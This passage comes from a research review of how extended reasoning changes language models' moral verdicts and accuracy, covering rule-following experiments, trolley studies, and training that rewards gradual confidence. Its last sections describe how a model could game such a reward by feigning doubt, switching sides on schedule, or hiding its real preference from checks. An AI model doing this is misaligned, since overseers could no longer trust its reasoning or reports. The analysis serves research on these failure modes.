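Reblitz-Richardson also cut some of the filler off partway, because the limit often interrupted the moral reasoning too. The table shows how the probability of the rule-breaking option changed, in percentage points:

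| Comparison | OLMo-3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning against filler | −7.7 | −35.0 |
| Moral reasoning against cut-off filler | −11.2 | −32.0 |
| Cut-off filler against filler | +3.4 | −3.0 (not significant) |
| 64 tokens of moral reasoning against filler | +2.4 (not significant) | −20.5 |

Moral reasoning reduced rule-breaking in both models, and its length can't explain the effect. The comparison with cut-off filler matters most for OLMo-3, which finished its reasoning within the limit in only 8% of runs. Interruption made OLMo-3 more likely to break the rule, so a comparison with ordinary filler understates the effect of moral reasoning. Llama finished in 90% of runs, and interruption had no clear effect on it. Because of this difference, the table can't show which model benefits more from deliberation.

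It also doesn't show what OLMo-3 would have done with more time. Reblitz-Richardson let OLMo-3 continue to 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios. Its decision stayed the same in 12 and changed in the other four, though not all in the same direction.

In another control, OLMo-3's filler included one sentence naming the moral rule at stake. This lowered rule-breaking by 2.5 points, about a third of the effect of the full reasoning, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 64%. A short prompt might therefore provide part of the benefit of delay.

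In nearly all these scenarios, following the rule was also the less harmful choice. Reblitz-Richardson therefore had Claude and GPT models write a separate set, and kept 264 scenarios in which following a written approval procedure would let an absent third party suffer a loss. The model being tested could follow the procedure, openly depart from it to prevent the loss, or contact the person in charge, which followed the rule but was too late to prevent the loss.

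Here moral reasoning made the protective choice less likely, by 7.6 points in OLMo-3 and 5.0 in Llama. OLMo-3 became more likely to follow the procedure, and Llama to contact the person in charge. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B made the protective choice in 54% of cases without reasoning and 25% with it. Reblitz-Richardson went through ten of the cases himself and made the protective choice in nine.

The result shows that extra deliberation can move a model towards a stated rule even when following it hurts someone. One person's view of ten cases can't settle what was right, and respect for procedures can be useful. If the same tendency applied to Nadia's case, a model that reasoned for longer might give more weight to her promise, because it is the most explicit commitment in the story, while her father goes on paying.

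### Does reasoning push verdicts in one direction?

Researchers have also asked whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that an OpenAI reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o to the classic trolley case and to the footbridge case, in which the only way to save five people is to push someone into the trolley's path. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and several wordings.

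GPT-4o had appeared to differ morally from the reasoning models on the trolley problem, but the difference came from the prompt's original wording, which made GPT-4o evasive. When asked "Should I pull the lever?", it answered yes in only 14% of runs and refused or gave no clear answer in 69%. When given a full description of the case, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes at least 99% of the time, much like the reasoning models.

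The footbridge result partly held up. With a full description, o3-mini favoured pushing in 71% of runs and o3 in 43%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. But when asked whether pushing was permissible, GPT-4o-mini said yes in 92% of runs, more often than either reasoning model. That figure may mean little, since on the trolley case GPT-4o-mini kept saying yes even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". The results may also reflect differences between the models other than reasoning.

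*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* reports that models with reasoning tend to favour choices based on consequences or rules, sometimes at the expense of autonomy and privacy, while models without it stay closer to human intuitions. The researchers regard this as a move away from human values, though a utilitarian might regard some of the changes as progress. The shift alone isn't enough to establish either view, and the evidence doesn't suggest that reasoning changes all verdicts in the same direction.

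### Reasoning past a good answer

A model that keeps reasoning can also abandon a good answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, forced models to answer after every step of their traces and looked for the first correct answer. The table shows the results for two models that read only text, on the GPQA science questions and a mathematics competition, AIME 2025:

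| Model and test | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Right at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, science | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, mathematics | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, science | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, mathematics | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

Reasoning clearly helped overall, but in 20% to 33% of cases the model gave the right answer at some point and then ended with a wrong one.

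For the science questions, some of those right answers were probably luck. Each question has four options, so a model that wavers will often land on the right one. Five independent random guesses would include it with probability

$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5\approx 76\%$$

Luck is a much less likely explanation in the mathematics competition, where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, although it has only 30 problems.

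Stopping a model once its answer looks stable can also lower accuracy, because a model can settle for a while on a wrong answer that it would later have corrected. Caldarella and colleagues tested models that also read images, stopping each reasoning trace when the answer had stayed the same for five steps. This roughly halved the length of the reasoning, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the share of questions on which the model lost a right answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%.

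The best place to stop is even harder to find in a moral trace. Suppose a model considers giving Nadia's brother until Sunday but finally recommends telling her father tonight. The later reasoning may contain a real objection to waiting, or it may have led the model away from the better advice. A forced answer would reveal the change, but the researcher would still have to judge the reasons for it.

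### Hiding the options

A model given a list of possible answers may pick one and then look for support. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, noticed this in puzzles about what people believe. In a typical story, several people move a vegetable between containers and leave the room one by one. The model must then choose, from up to 15 containers, the one where one person thinks another person thinks the vegetable is. In their reasoning traces, models often went through the options looking for reasons to choose each one, instead of following the story.

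When the researchers removed the options, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 48.1% to 62.9% for a small Qwen3 model. With the Qwen3 model's reasoning switched off, removing the options lowered its accuracy from 55.7% to 51.0%.

Gong and colleagues then built a method they call think-to-match. The model reasons without seeing the options. When it finishes, or is about to write "wait" for the third time, the software inserts the options and the model chooses the closest. This improved accuracy on the puzzles but not on two other tests with more open questions. One question was why a girl smiled at another child in a playground. The model decided the smile might mean they had agreed to go to the park, which was not among the options.

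The gains on the puzzles may come partly from a length limit. The researchers capped replies at 2,048 tokens where they could (roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters), and R1's errors were concentrated in replies of that length. Many of those replies may have been cut off before the model gave an answer. When the researchers stopped the small Qwen3 model's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. Removing the options could help by shortening the reasoning, and think-to-match by forcing an answer in time. The same problem affects the researchers' finding that o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 69.3% at its highest.

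Moral dilemmas are more like the playground question than the puzzles. If a model analyses Nadia's case freely and settles on "give him until Sunday", a later choice between "tell him" and "keep the promise" would force it to abandon that conclusion. The mismatch would be useful to know about, since the list might have left out the best option. A prompt that introduces options late should therefore let the model reject them all.

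Models that aren't given answer options may not give a verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their four models the Reddit posts with no instructions. The share of replies that blamed the poster fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% contained no verdict. Many offered support and practical advice instead. This test removed both the request for a judgment and the labels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the options. The replies were also sorted by an AI model, whose labels matched those of human raters on only about half of a small sample and were more often "no verdict". Still, a user who wants a decision should probably ask for one without listing the possible answers.

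### Training models to become confident gradually

Gai and colleagues changed the training itself. They started from the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1 and added a penalty for early confidence. During training, they cut each trace at six checkpoints and collected ten forced answers at each. If *c*ₖ is the share of *correct* answers at checkpoint *k*, and *w*ₖ is a fixed weight, the training signal for a trace becomes

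$$A' = A-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k c_k$$

where *A* is the ordinary signal and η sets the strength of the penalty. The weights are positive for early checkpoints and negative for late ones. The table applies them to two invented traces that both end with the right answer:

| Checkpoint | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | |
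| Early: share correct | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.05 |
| Gradual: share correct | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.70 |

For the gradual trace, the sum is 0 + 0.06 + 0.04 − 0.06 − 0.24 − 0.50 = −0.70. Training subtracts this score, so with η at 1 the gradual trace gains 0.70 and the early one only 0.05. The formula also penalizes a model for abandoning a good answer as it keeps reasoning. A trace that was right at the first three checkpoints and wrong at the last three would score +0.9 and so lose 0.9.

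The largest gain came on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 936 from 467, 55 and 524. On a hard version, accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary training to 61.1%, and the share of traces with a reasoning flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

Part of the gain on the hard version came from the partial credit that the new signal gives to traces that reach the right answer along the way but end up wrong. When Gai and colleagues removed that credit by applying the signal only to traces that ended correctly, accuracy rose by 24 points instead of 42. This is much better evidence that early confidence does harm than their earlier comparison of flaws in existing traces, at least for puzzles that need several steps.

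The gains were smaller on other tasks. On AIME 2025, the share of problems a small model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 36.7% to 43.3% (from 11 problems to 13). On hard problems from another math collection, a larger model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 32.2% to 35.1%. On science questions, three models gained between 2.9 and 5.8 points.

After the training, a model also mentioned misleading hints more often. When the researchers added a hint to the competition problems, the model mentioned it in 22.2% of traces, up from 15.2%.

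### What could replace the right answer?

This method doesn't directly apply to Nadia's case because the training requires knowing which forced answers are correct. The simplest substitute for the correct answer would be the model's own final verdict, which Gai and colleagues used when they measured confidence in existing traces. The training would then reward a model for starting out unsure and ending up certain, whatever its verdict.

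A model could score well on that reward without weighing anything. The best possible score, −0.9, goes to a trace whose forced answers never match the final verdict at the first three checkpoints and always match it at the last three, rather than to one that shifts gradually. A model could achieve this by arguing for keeping the promise in the first half of every trace and then switching to "tell him". It might also learn to give a different answer whenever the prompt cuts its reasoning short.

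A model could also earn some reward in mathematics by pretending to be unsure, since a wrong answer at an early checkpoint improves the score. But pretending can't raise its accuracy, so the higher accuracy on Countdown shows that the training changed more than how unsure the model appeared. Moral dilemmas don't allow this check.

Rewarding doubtful language would be even worse. Of the three reasoning models whose traces van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined, QwQ-32B used the most tentative words, such as "perhaps" and "might", at 3.9 per 100 words. It also took a side early most often and seriously tested its view least often, so developers who rewarded traces for sounding undecided could easily get more traces like QwQ's.

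Using majority opinion in place of the right answer would train models to agree with the majority, even where reasonable people differ. Expert criteria like those of *MOREBENCH* would reward a reasoning trace for covering the main considerations even when none of them could still change the verdict.

A more promising target is how a model responds to new facts. At a random point in the trace, developers could add the news that Nadia's brother plans to confess on Sunday, then reward the model if it reaches the verdict it usually gives when told this from the start. They would have to choose facts that change the verdict when given at the start, or a model could earn the reward by ignoring every new fact. They would also need to penalise the model for changing its verdict in response to irrelevant news.

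This would reward a model for staying open to reasons without requiring anyone to decide what Nadia should do. However, the standard is the model's own response to the full case, so the training would not correct a model that neglects the brother's plan even when it knows about the plan from the start.

Developers could check for pretence afterwards with an activation probe they hadn't used in training. If the probe still predicted the final verdict from the first word about as well as before, while the forced answers had become much less certain, the model might only have learned to hide its preference. Developers should also test plain cases such as Plato's borrowed weapon, because learning to hesitate before refusing to return a weapon to a madman doesn't make a model a more careful judge.
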